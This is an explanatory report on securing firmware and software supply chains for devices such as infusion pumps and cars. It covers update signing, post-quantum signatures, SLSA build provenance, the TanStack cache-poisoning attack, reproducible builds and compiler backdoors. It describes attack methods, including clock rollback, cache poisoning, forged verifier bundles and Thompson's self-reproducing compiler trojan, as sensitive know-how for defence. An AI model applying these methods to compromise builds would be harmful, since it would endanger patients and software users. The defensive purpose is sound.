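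Expiry dates also need a trustworthy clock. If an attacker sets a unit's clock back, the unit will accept expired metadata, and the attacker can keep the unit on an old version. If the clock is too far ahead, the unit treats valid metadata as expired and refuses genuine updates. Uptane advises against using GPS as a source of secure time because attackers often fake civilian GPS signals.

### Use and failures in practice

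The Uptane project lists open-source projects that follow all or part of its standard, including aktualizr and Notary, and commercial versions from HERE Technologies and Airbiquity. These show that engineers can build the scheme, but not how many cars use it or how many units in those cars perform full verification. There is little public evidence of how Uptane withstands real attackers, so the case for it depends mainly on analysis of what each key allows its holder to do.

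Researchers have defeated the kind of protected counter that some devices use against downgrade attacks. According to TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job*, a team at the Technical University of Berlin broke such counters in PCs. In one brand of memory chip, briefly disturbing the voltage exposed the key that protects the counter in about a second. In AMD's processors, the security component never checked that the counter had gone up. The team needed physical access and custom hardware for these attacks, and used them to guess PINs rather than to install old firmware. But a pump or car that relies on a similar counter could have a similar weakness, and people other than the owner often handle both. Even a counter that works perfectly can prevent a return to an earlier version when the new one is faulty.

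The main difficulty in replacing a stolen key is doing it quickly. In November 2026, an incident occurred involving a private key at eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* reports that Firefox's developers protected its users within three hours of disclosure. They could do this because browsers are usually online and automatically download lists of cancelled keys. A pump in a storage room cannot receive such a list, and the hospitals that took a median of 22 to 192 days to update drug libraries would leave a stolen key working far longer than three hours.

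### When the algorithm itself weakens

Every signature scheme relies on a mathematical problem that is too hard to solve in practice. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve schemes, which use curves such as P-256, rely on a different problem and have much shorter keys. If an attacker finds a fast way to solve a scheme's problem, they can calculate the secret key from the public one instead of having to steal it. A 3-of-5 threshold won't help against this if all five keys use the same scheme.

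Most signature schemes weaken gradually. According to Mozilla, early web encryption used 512-bit RSA keys, and the minimum rose to 1,024 bits in 2012 and 2,048 in 2014. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made it cheaper to forge signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A controller built in 2012 with a 1,024-bit key and a 20-year working life would still be due to stay in service for about six more years.

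The maker of that controller could replace the ordinary firmware with a version that uses longer keys, as long as the update arrives before anyone can forge the old signature. But the program in read-only memory will keep using the old key and the old scheme until someone replaces the chip. The hardware may not support anything newer either. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that most TPMs more than a couple of years old can handle only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. TPMs are security chips that store keys and sign with them.

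When a device receives a new key, it must also stop accepting the old one. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* explains that a car or router that still trusts an old root key can be fooled by signatures forged with that key, however many better keys it holds. This is one reason signatures have changed more slowly than encryption. Xataka cites a test of 40 well-known websites, of which 37 had adopted post-quantum encryption and none had adopted post-quantum signatures. Post-quantum schemes are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break both RSA and elliptic curves if anyone built a large enough one.

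The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned buyers of equipment for military and intelligence systems that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", in a statement quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Equipment bought without post-quantum protection could need costly hardware replacement later.

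### Signatures made from hashes

One family of post-quantum signatures needs only a hash function, which a device must have anyway to check an update. In the simplest version, the maker generates 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a firmware file, the maker hashes the file to 256 bits and reveals the first number in each pair if the corresponding bit is 0, or the second if it is 1. The device hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the published hashes. To sign a different file, a forger would need some of the unrevealed numbers, which nobody can work out from their hashes.

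The maker can safely use each set of numbers to sign only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the numbers and let a forger combine those from both signatures. The maker therefore prepares many sets and joins their public values in a tree, hashing them in pairs until a single value remains. The device needs to hold only that value. A tree with ten levels of pairing allows 1,024 signatures, while a maker that signs four releases a year for 20 years needs only 80.

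LMS and XMSS are standard schemes that apply this principle with a more compact method of signing once. The NSA lists both for software and firmware signatures in CNSA 2.0, its set of approved algorithms, according to slides by Stern (2026). For general use, it lists ML-DSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 2022, the agency aimed for national security systems to use only CNSA 2.0 algorithms for signing software and firmware by 2030, according to FCW's *How NSA plans to shield high-impact systems against quantum threats* (2022). These rules do not cover ordinary cars and infusion pumps, though some suppliers may serve both markets.

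LMS and XMSS suit firmware because a maker signs rarely and from one place, but the maker must keep an accurate record of which one-time keys it has used. If a technician restores the signing computer from last month's backup, the computer may reuse a key already used for a release. ML-DSA needs no such record, but its signatures are larger. At the strength the NSA requires, an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256 and one or two thousand for typical LMS settings.

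Newer mathematical problems have also been studied for less time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers used the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. On 30 November the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees no real threat in it, because the attack would need resources far beyond any realistic future computer, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. A hash-based scheme is still the more cautious choice for a key that nobody can replace for 20 years. If the device has enough memory, its maker could also permanently store two public keys in the chip, one for LMS and one for ML-DSA,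 and require both signatures.

### The December 2026 findings

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The companies are withholding their methods and moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

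Neither company named an algorithm, so nobody outside can infer from the announcement whether any update signature is at risk.

Three days earlier, the NSA had responded by urging operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly said that the advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They named no affected systems but listed healthcare and energy among the critical sectors that need to prepare, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

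Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at Britain's NCSC, called the discovery new and "valid" and said it relates to algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. The NCSC agreed that there is no immediate and widespread threat and kept its target dates of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, advised "a measured approach" for most users in an NCSC statement.

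Outside experts have guessed at which algorithms are affected. The NSA told operators to look for several kinds of key, including those on elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but did not mention RSA. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concludes from this that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. Garrett also suspects P-256 but says no outsider knows how weak it might be. From 15 March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will show warnings for websites certified by an authority with a P-256 key, according to Root.cz's *Chrome plánuje prestať dôverovať kľúčom P-256 certifikačných autorít*.

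All of this is consistent with a weakness in P-256 but does not prove one. In Xataka's article, Ryan Hurst points out that the NSA had already dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015 and that no attack came to light. His objection does not explain why the NSA now also lists EdDSA, another common elliptic-curve scheme. Mozilla's engineers, who had not been told what the discovery was, do not believe that the P-384 and 4,096-bit RSA keys that mainly protect Firefox's updates are at immediate risk.

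The latest reports give no new information about the algorithms. On 6 December, AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately comment, and the companies appeared to be continuing the research.

A device maker can act without knowing the answer. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA's list of actions includes an inventory of the algorithms in use, including how each device checks its firmware. For each model in service, the maker needs to know which scheme the read-only program uses and whether the chip can support another. The maker can then replace the keys that an update can change and plan new hardware for the rest.

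## What does a signed record of the build process prove?

The pump maker's signature shows who approved the firmware file, but not how it was built. The same limitation meant that SolarWinds' staff could unknowingly sign a backdoored program. An attestation, which is a signed statement about how software was made or checked, can supply some of the missing information. The most common kind records the program's provenance, meaning its source, builder and build settings.

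### An attestation for the dose limit

Written out in words, the record for the new pump firmware might read:

> The maker's build service produced the file "firmware 5.2", whose hash begins 1d1ea2, from revision a1b2c3 of the maker's official source code. The service used the release settings and included version 3.1 of the wireless module, whose hash begins 9a8e94. The build ran from 10:30 to 10:35 on 15 January.

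The build service writes this as machine-readable data and signs it. If an engineer builds with the test settings by mistake, the record will list them. If someone builds from a private copy of the source code, the record will show the wrong source. If an attacker swaps the finished file afterwards, as at OVHcloud, its hash will no longer match the record. The record only helps if somebody compares it with what it should contain.

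### Who signs which record

A provenance record covers one build, whereas in-toto, a free framework, covers a whole series of steps. The project's owner signs a plan in advance, called a layout, that lists the steps, the keys of the people or machines that may perform each one, and the files that each may receive and produce. Whoever performs a step then signs a list of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. For the pump, the layout could require the build service to compile the firmware and a separate laboratory to test it. If someone altered the firmware on the way to the laboratory, the laboratory's hash would not match the build service's, and the check would fail.

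By default, a list of rules in an in-toto layout allows any file that no rule mentions, as *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) points out. The specification recommends ending each list with a rule that forbids everything else, but the layout's owner has to remember to add it.

Every signer also needs a key, and an attacker can steal a key that stays in use for years. Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids long-lived keys by using ones that last for minutes. A build job proves its identity to Sigstore with a temporary token from the build platform. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, for the job's newly made key. The job signs its record and discards the key.

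Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log. The log joins its entries in a tree of hashes, so nobody can change or delete an old one unnoticed. A buyer can use the log to confirm that the job signed while its certificate was valid. A maker can search it for signatures under its name that it never made. The log does not stop an attacker who takes over a running build job, because that attacker can get a certificate just as the job would.

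A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program. The maker usually writes it and may sign it. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredient list on a food package, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make such a list credible. An SBOM is most useful after someone discovers a problem. When the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered in March 2024, a hospital with an SBOM for each device could have searched for the affected versions. A month earlier, the same SBOMs would have named the library correctly but not revealed the backdoor.

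A hospital cannot examine hundreds of such records for every device it buys. It can instead rely on a trusted verifier, which checks the records and signs a single result, called a verification summary. The hospital then depends on the verifier's competence and honesty.

| Record | Who signs it | What the buyer must check besides the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The build platform | The file's hash; whether the buyer trusts this builder; the source and settings |
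| in-toto layout and step records | The project's owner signs the layout; whoever performs a step signs its record | Whether the right parties performed every step; whether the hashes agree; whether the rules forbid unlisted files |
| Source attestation | The system that stores the source code | Which rules the system enforced for this revision |
| SBOM | Usually the maker, if anyone | Whether the list is complete and belongs to this file |
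| Verification summary | A trusted verifier | Which file and which policy the verifier checked |

### The SLSA levels

SLSA grades builds and source code separately. Its Build Track has had three levels above zero since version 1.0. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added the Source Track (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | Build Track | Source Track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists, perhaps unsigned | The project uses a version control system |
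| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | The system keeps an unbroken history and signs a record of each change |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | The system continuously enforces the owner's rules |
| 4 | (no such level) | Two trusted people agree to every change |

According to SLSA's Build Track, Level 1 helps prevent mistakes, but its record is trivial to forge. Level 2 protects against tampering after the build, and Level 3 against tampering during it. A malicious insider who runs the platform can still produce a false record with a valid signature.

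SLSA's *Source* requirements for Source Level 4 include approval of the final version of a change. If the owner temporarily switches a rule off, the record of continuous enforcement must restart from the next revision. But an owner may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, a program that proposes new versions of dependencies, so automated changes can enter a Level 4 project without two people reading them.

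A product's SLSA level does not cover its components. The pump firmware could reach Build Level 3 while including a wireless module that someone compiled on a laptop. SLSA also does not require the provenance to list every dependency.

### What a buyer has to check

Under SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification, the buyer first lists the builders it trusts and the highest level at which it trusts each one. A builder cannot raise its level by claiming a higher one. The buyer then checks the record's signature, confirms that the record describes the file in question, and looks up the builder on the list.

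The buyer then compares the record with the values it expects. The important entries are the official source and any settings that a person starting the build could choose. The buyer should reject a setting it doesn't recognise. It can learn the expected values from the maker. It can also accept the first release and treat any later difference as suspicious, but this is less safe because the first release could be an attacker's.

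These checks are easier for software with public source code than for most medical devices. A hospital usually cannot see a pump maker's source code, so it cannot tell whether revision a1b2c3 is the right one. SLSA suggests that buyers of such products write the requirements into the contract or ask for an outside audit. The maker is better placed to check provenance. It could set its signing computer to sign only firmware that has an acceptable record, so the pump would not have to run the complicated checks.

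### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of free components for building web applications. Its router for React, a web toolkit, has more than 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The project publishes its packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. GitHub's build service makes each release and attaches signed provenance.

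On the morning of 11 May 2026, an attacker proposed a change to TanStack's source code. To measure how each proposal would affect the program's size, an automated job built the proposed code with some of the project's own privileges before any maintainer had looked at it. The attacker's code used those privileges to put altered components into a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. The attacker then emptied the proposal, so that it appeared to change nothing, and closed it.

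The altered components lay in the cache for almost eight hours. At about 19:15 UTC a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the normal release job. The job loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code, which copied the temporary token that proved the job's identity. The attacker used this token to publish 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages, between about 19:20 and 19:26, according to *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database. The attacker did not need a maintainer's password and did not change the official source code.

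The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys from anyone who installed them. They also looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of those. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)*, another database entry, notes known use in ransomware campaigns. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion affected the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

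An outside researcher reported the attack about 20 minutes after the malicious releases. TanStack's account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, admits that the project had no internal alert and credits luck for the early discovery. The malware broke the project's tests, so the release job failed and skipped its normal publishing step, but the attacker's code had already published the packages. A more careful attacker who kept the tests working might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Removal took longer than discovery because npm does not let a project withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to do it.

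GitHub (2026) has since changed a standard build component to block common forms of the unsafe set-up by default. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that on 26 June GitHub also stopped such jobs from writing to the main cache.

### Did the attack defeat Level 3?

All 84 malicious versions had valid provenance, which correctly named GitHub's build service, TanStack's official repository and the normal release job. Unit 42 called this the first documented case of a worm (a program that spreads by itself) publishing malicious npm packages with valid Build Level 3 provenance. Several other reports also put the provenance at Level 3.

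The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. Level 3 requires the build platform to stop one build from planting false entries in a cache that another uses, influencing a later build's environment, or reaching the platform's secrets. The TanStack attacker did all three. A platform that met Level 3 would therefore have blocked this route at the cache.

The SLSA project is defending its own framework when it claims that Level 3 would have stopped the attack, but the published requirements support the claim. Level 3, unlike Level 2, requires isolation between builds, which GitHub's shared cache did not provide. The claim is inferred from those requirements rather than tested, and it covers only this route of attack. The SLSA project accepts that its framework does not assess whether a software project's automated jobs are safely configured, and that the same mistake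 could let an attacker steal publishing credentials in other ways.

The mislabelling matters to buyers because the signature looks the same at either level. A buyer who accepted only Level 3 builders would have rejected the malicious packages, along with every genuine TanStack release from the same builder. Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by using a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, but buyers then have to trust whoever controls that procedure.

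SLSA also acknowledges that, at every level, a build platform can accurately record what ran, but the record cannot prove that the result is uncompromised or that the producer meant to run that code. Once malicious code is running inside a trusted build, no rule about the resulting record can undo the damage. In the TanStack case, a check for the expected builder, repository and job would have passed.

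They suggest an alarm for any package that appears during a failed build, and say it could have shortened the exposure by hours. An alarm would have alerted TanStack sooner, but an outsider reported the problem within about 20 minutes. Much of the remaining delay came from npm's removal process, which an alarm would not have changed. The alarm also would not have gone off if the attacker had kept the tests working.

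Unit 42 reports that three weeks later, on 1 June 2026, an attacker used an employee's stolen GitHub account to add malicious code to several Red Hat repositories without review. The attacker then started the normal build jobs, which published at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance. The attack did not rely on a cache, and Level 3 isolation would not have stopped it, because the malicious code was in the source revision that the record named. A buyer who also required a source attestation showing two-person review could have refused these packages, if Red Hat issued such attestations for its genuine releases.

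Both attacks hit web software, and most pump firmware contains no npm packages. But a device maker that lets test builds and release builds share a cache has the same weakness as the TanStack build, although an attacker would usually need access to the company's network first.

### Builds attested by secure hardware

Even at Level 3, the buyer has to trust the company that runs the build platform. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that replaces most of this trust with trust in a processor. The system runs each build in a new virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the company's software cannot read or alter it.

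As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software that loads and combines the result with the previous total:

new measurement = hash(old measurement + hash of the component)

The final measurement depends on every component and the order they loaded in. Kettle fetches the source code and dependencies, checks them against a list of expected hashes, runs the build and writes the provenance. It then passes the provenance's hash to the processor, which signs that hash together with the measurement. The signing key never leaves the chip, so neither the operator nor the build can copy it.

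A buyer checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD or Intel processor, that the measurement matches a known release of Kettle, and that the hashes of the provenance and the program agree. The buyer does not need to repeat the build. An outsider can rebuild Kettle's virtual machine from public source code to confirm the published measurement. The fresh machine and the hash checks would have blocked the altered cache in the TanStack attack.

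Arko and Asad accept that their records show where code came from, not what it was meant to do. If the source code or an approved dependency already contains a backdoor, Kettle will include it in the build. Kettle also does not protect against flaws in the processor or its firmware, physical attacks on the chip, or an operator who refuses to run the build. Secrets can also leak through side channels, such as how long an operation takes.

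A more immediate weakness is that Kettle's recorder runs in the same virtual machine as the code being built. Encrypted memory protects both from the operator, but no barrier inside the machine yet protects the recorder from a malicious build script. If such a script took control of the machine, it could change the provenance before the processor signed it. An earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) puts the build in a separate sandbox for this reason, and Arko and Asad, who work for the company that develops Kettle, plan to add one. Their paper gives no results from attempts to attack Kettle. Their claim to meet Level 3 is therefore open to doubt when the build code is hostile.

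### When the checking program is wrong

A sound record gives no protection if the program that checks it accepts forgeries. Hill wrote a verifier for bundles of evidence that support claims about AI agents. An outside engineer submitted a bundle that claimed 9,999 results where the evidence contained 3. The engineer had replaced one evidence file with the word "null" and recorded the new file's hash correctly. The verifier had nothing to compare, so it detected no mismatch and reported a pass.

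Hill fixed the fault and then found four more ways to forge a bundle. In one, writing a number as text made the verifier skip the comparison. In another, capitalising the severity labels on failed tests gave those failures a weight of zero, which lowered a vulnerability score from 0.45 to 0.

Hill next disabled, one at a time, the 112 places where the verifier could refuse a bundle. The tests did not detect the change in 75 cases. Adding tests for the four known faults barely helped, moving coverage from 37 of 112 refusals to 39 of 119. Writing a test for each refusal raised it to 112 of 119.

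This is one person's measurement of one small program, which does not check build records. But Hill cites a similar flaw from 2022 in cosign, the Sigstore project's signing tool. When a user asked cosign to confirm that a package had a particular type of attestation, it could report success even if the package had only a validly signed attestation of another type. A device maker should therefore test that its own verifier rejects packages whose build records are missing, empty or of the wrong type.

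### False records and true ones

Strictly checking a build record works well for exposing a false account of where a file came from, but much less well when the account is true and the program is harmful anyway. The XZ Utils attacker added a script by hand to the release archive, so the archive could not have had a genuine record from an automated builder working only from the public source code. If distributors had insisted on such a record, the attacker would have had to put the script in the repository, where other developers would have been more likely to see it.

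| What went wrong | What the build record would contain | Would a strict check reject the program? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the file after the build (OVHcloud) | The hash of the original file | Yes |
| Someone builds from an unofficial copy of the source | The wrong source | Yes |
| An engineer uses the test settings | The test settings | Yes, if the buyer knows which settings to expect |
| A maintainer adds a script to the release archive by hand (XZ Utils) | No genuine record from the expected builder | Yes, unless the script is also in the official source |
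| One build plants altered files in another (TanStack) | The right source, builder and job | Only if the buyer insists on a Level 3 builder |
| A stolen account adds code without review (Red Hat) | The right repository and builder, and the malicious revision | Only if the buyer also requires proof of review |
| An attacker controls the build platform (SolarWinds) | Possibly the clean source and the hash of the backdoored file | No; someone has to repeat the build elsewhere |
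| Two reviewers approve milligrams instead of micrograms | A true and complete account | No |

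## How can outsiders check that a program was built from its published source?

An attacker who controls a build platform can make it sign a false record. Outsiders can detect this by building the same source code on their own machines and comparing the result with the file the maker ships. The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds the same source in the same specified environment gets the same file, bit for bit. Few programs have reproducible builds until somebody works to make them reproducible.

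### Why two builds of the same source differ

If two engineers at the pump maker build firmware 5.2 from the same source code on different days, both files will enforce the same dose limit, but their hashes will probably differ. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps as the most common reason, followed by the names of the folders where the build ran.

| Cause | How it gets into the file | Remedy |
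|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build stores the current date and time | Store a fixed date instead, such as that of the last change to the source |
| File order | The operating system lists files in no fixed order, and the build joins them in that order | Sort the list first |
| Build paths | The compiler records the folder that held the source | Use the same folder everywhere, or have the compiler record a neutral name |
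| Random identifiers | A tool gives each file a random serial number | Calculate the number from the file's contents, or use another tool |

The clock app of GNOME, a Linux desktop, stopped being reproducible in early 2026 because the serial numbers in its sound files varied between builds. Its developers fixed this by switching to another audio converter, according to Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of the work on reproducible builds.

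Some mismatches have causes outside the source code. One rebuilder could not match the Arch Linux copy of grep, a text-search tool, although Arch's own rebuilder had matched it earlier. Reproducible Builds (2026) traces the difference to translations that the build downloads from the internet. A maker can prevent this by storing a copy of every download with the source.

Harmless differences between builds matter because they can hide harmful ones. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025) point out in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* that a single changed bit can be enough for an attack. If a build is not reproducible, a mismatch could come from a timestamp or a backdoor, and outsiders cannot tell which from the hashes alone.

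### From published source to a refused update

Debian has the most developed system for checking this. When its servers build a package, they also write a file listing the exact versions of the compiler and everything else installed. Independent parties called rebuilders use this list to recreate the environment, build the source again, and publish whether the result matches the package on Debian's download server. Levsen counted five or six rebuilders for Debian in May 2026 and appealed for more.

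Publishing rebuilders' results protects users only if the software installing a package acts on them. In 2025 Méndez Veiga and Hänggi knew of no package manager or app store that did. Reproducible Builds (2026) has since described a working demonstration for Debian called repro-threshold. It intercepts each download, requests signed confirmation from the rebuilders, and refuses to install the package unless enough of them confirm both the package and each of its dependencies.

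A hospital's pump server could do this checking for its infusion pumps, consulting the rebuilders and passing on only the firmware that enough of them had confirmed. Since the rebuilders do not have the maker's secret key, they would compare the program without its signature.

### How many rebuilders have to agree?

Suppose the pump server requires confirmation from three rebuilders out of five. An attacker who has replaced the firmware then needs at least three of them to report a false match. If the attacker has an independent 5% chance of corrupting each rebuilder, the chance of this is about 0.12%, by the same calculation as for the pump maker's five root keys. If each rebuilder is out of action 5% of the time, the chance that too few remain to confirm a genuine update is also 0.12%. A rule that required both of two rebuilders would allow a false match 0.25% of the time, but it would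 delay a genuine update almost 10% of the time, which could be dangerous if the update fixed a faulty dose limit.

These figures depend on the rebuilders failing independently, but in practice they share tools and source code. They all install the same compiler, because the recorded environment specifies it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker has put a backdoor in that compiler. The chance of a false match then rises to about 1.1% (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012), and a hundred extra rebuilders could not bring it below 1%. Malicious source code has the same effect, because every rebuilder will build it. Debian's rebuilders also mostly run the same program, rebuilderd, so a flaw in its comparison step could mislead all of them.

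### Debian's requirement

On 10 May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The day before, the team had begun blocking packages from "testing", the collection that will become Debian's next stable release, forky. It blocks new packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce, and new versions of packages already in testing if they can no longer be reproduced.

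Packages that were never reproducible can stay for now. Gevers (2026) writes in *bits from the release team* that a maintainer who cannot fix a package may ask for an exception and explain why. Levsen adds that the team has exempted the components of Debian's installer and can ignore results for some types of processor.

On 9 May, rebuilders could match 97.2% of forky's packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs and 91.1% for one family of IBM processors. The work behind these figures began more than ten years ago, and Levsen counted 4,347 fixed bugs.

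The reproducibility rate was much lower for security updates to the current stable release, at 82.7%. Only 15 source packages caused the failures, but a user who insisted on reproducible software would have had to refuse more than one security package in six. A hospital or carmaker that adopts this rule therefore needs a procedure for urgent fixes that are not reproducible.

Debian also has an older test, which builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. It is good for finding the causes of differences, but it doesn't cover the files that users install, so Gevers considers the newer check more important. The only way to catch a compromised build server is to compare its actual output with somebody else's.

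### Python and Java packages

Other collections are far behind Debian. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, took 12,180 releases of popular Python packages, excluded 1,731 with compiled parts, and tried to rebuild the rest with two automatic tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild. Macaron produced a package for 68.0% of the releases it was tried on, and 15.4% of those packages were identical to the published files. Oss-rebuild produced a package for 56.5%, of which 19.1% were identical. With either tool, only about one in ten of the releases tried was rebuilt identically.

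If every mismatch raised an alarm, engineers would soon ignore the alarms. Dietrich and White found most of the variation in descriptive files, such as one that names the version of the build tool. They wrote a program, daleq4py, that removes known harmless differences before it compares two packages. When the rebuild started from equivalent source code, the program accepted 60.2% of macaron's results and 78.9% of oss-rebuild's. The accepted results covered only 34% and 42%, respectively, of the releases they set out to rebuild.

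This looser comparison also requires outsiders to trust its rules. Dietrich and White designed them to ignore only differences that cannot affect behaviour, but checked this by reading the rules rather than with a computer-checked proof. A mistaken rule could let an attacker's change through.

It can also be hard to find the right source. Macaron built version 1.5.1 of the freezegun package when it was meant to build 1.5.2, because it relied on the package's signed provenance, which recorded the revision that started the release job. The job then made another revision to update the version number.

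*On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich, 2026) examines Java packages that Google and Oracle rebuild for their customers. The study covers 85 releases of 28 packages, chosen because the source code of the original and the rebuild was already known to differ, so it does not measure how common the problem is. The differences came mainly from code that tools generate during the build. In 23 of the 28 packages, at least one source file did not exist in the project's repository. The output of one code generator, ANTLR, varied across ten runs of the same build. An attacker who compromised such a tool could add code that no reviewer of the repository would see.

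Neither study covers software much like pump firmware, which is almost entirely compiled code. Debian's packages are a closer match, and OpenWrt, a free operating system for home routers, is closer still. Reproducible Builds (2026) reports that a public page now shows the results of rebuilding OpenWrt's firmware images.

### Would rebuilding have exposed SolarWinds and XZ Utils?

The SolarWinds intruders never altered the source code repository, so anyone who built Orion from it on a clean machine would have got a copy that lacked the backdoor and did not match the one SolarWinds distributed.

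Orion's source code is secret, so only SolarWinds or someone it trusted could have rebuilt the program and compared the result with the released version. The build would also have had to be reproducible already, or the backdoor would have been one difference among many.

According to Reproducible Builds, the DevGuard project, which makes security software, checks each release by building it on GitHub and again on government-hosted servers, then comparing the hashes. An altered cache like the one in the TanStack attack would cause a mismatch unless the attacker had planted it on both platforms.

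Ordinary rebuilding would not have detected the XZ Utils backdoor. Debian's servers built XZ from the release archive, which contained the malicious script. Rebuilders would have started from the same archive and produced the same backdoored library, so their builds would have matched Debian's.

Comparing builds from two different copies of the source could have exposed the XZ backdoor. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, tested this on NixOS, another Linux distribution, by building the malicious version of XZ once from the release archive and once from GitHub's automatic snapshot of the repository. The two libraries were identical, because the script installed the backdoor only if it detected certain other Linux systems. When Malka set the variable that the script checked for, the library from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger and contained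 an extra function that belongs to the backdoor.

A distributor checking for an unknown attack would not know which variable to set, as Malka did. The method would therefore have worked on the systems the attacker was targeting, such as Debian, but failed on NixOS. It also requires a program that builds reproducibly, as XZ did in all 17 versions of the NixOS package collection from 2017 to 2023 that Malka sampled.

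Comparing the archive directly with the repository would turn up mismatches even in honest archives, because they contain generated files. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) describes two ways round this problem. Distributors can refuse archives that differ from the repository, or someone can write a recipe for making the archive from the repository that outsiders can repeat. Malka notes that the database project PostgreSQL already makes its archives reproducible.

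Debian still has gaps in checking source code before it is built. In January 2026, about 8% of the source archives in its development version could not be shown to match those published by the original projects, according to Debian's *Include git commit id and git tree id in *.changes files* (2026). Verifying those archives would not have stopped the XZ attack, because Jia Tan's archive was the one the project had published.

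Reproducible Builds reports that Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki propose recording which files a build reads. Such a record might have shown the XZ build opening files supposedly included for testing, but someone would have had to recognise that as suspicious.

### A backdoor that lives in the compiler

In an award lecture published in 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. It relies on the fact that programmers usually build a new version of a compiler with the previous one. The attack on a pump would go like this:

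1. The attacker adds two rules to the compiler's source code. The first rule removes the dose check whenever the compiler translates pump firmware. The second adds both rules whenever the compiler translates its own source code.
2. The attacker builds this source code and gets an infected compiler.
3. The attacker deletes both rules from the source code and builds it again with the infected compiler, which puts the rules back into the new program.

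The source code of both the compiler and the firmware is now clean, but any later version of the compiler built with an infected one will also be infected. Five rebuilders who use an infected compiler will all produce firmware without a dose check, and their hashes will match.

David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler of different origin. Call the suspect compiler A and its source code S. Call the second compiler T. An investigator first builds S with A and checks that the result is A again, which confirms that the build is reproducible. The test then has three steps:

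1. Build S with T. The result, B1, contains different machine instructions from A, because T translates code in its own way. But B1 should behave as S specifies.
2. Build S with B1. The result is B2.
3. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

If A is clean, both A and B2 are what a compiler that follows S produces from S, so they must be identical. If A is infected, it contains the attacker's rules and B2 does not, so they will differ.

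The second compiler can be slow, and it can have its own backdoor, provided that it translates S correctly. An attacker would have to plant matching rules in both compilers to pass the test. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so someone still has to read S for malicious code. An accidental translation error in S would also pass the test, and ruling that out requires a verified compiler.

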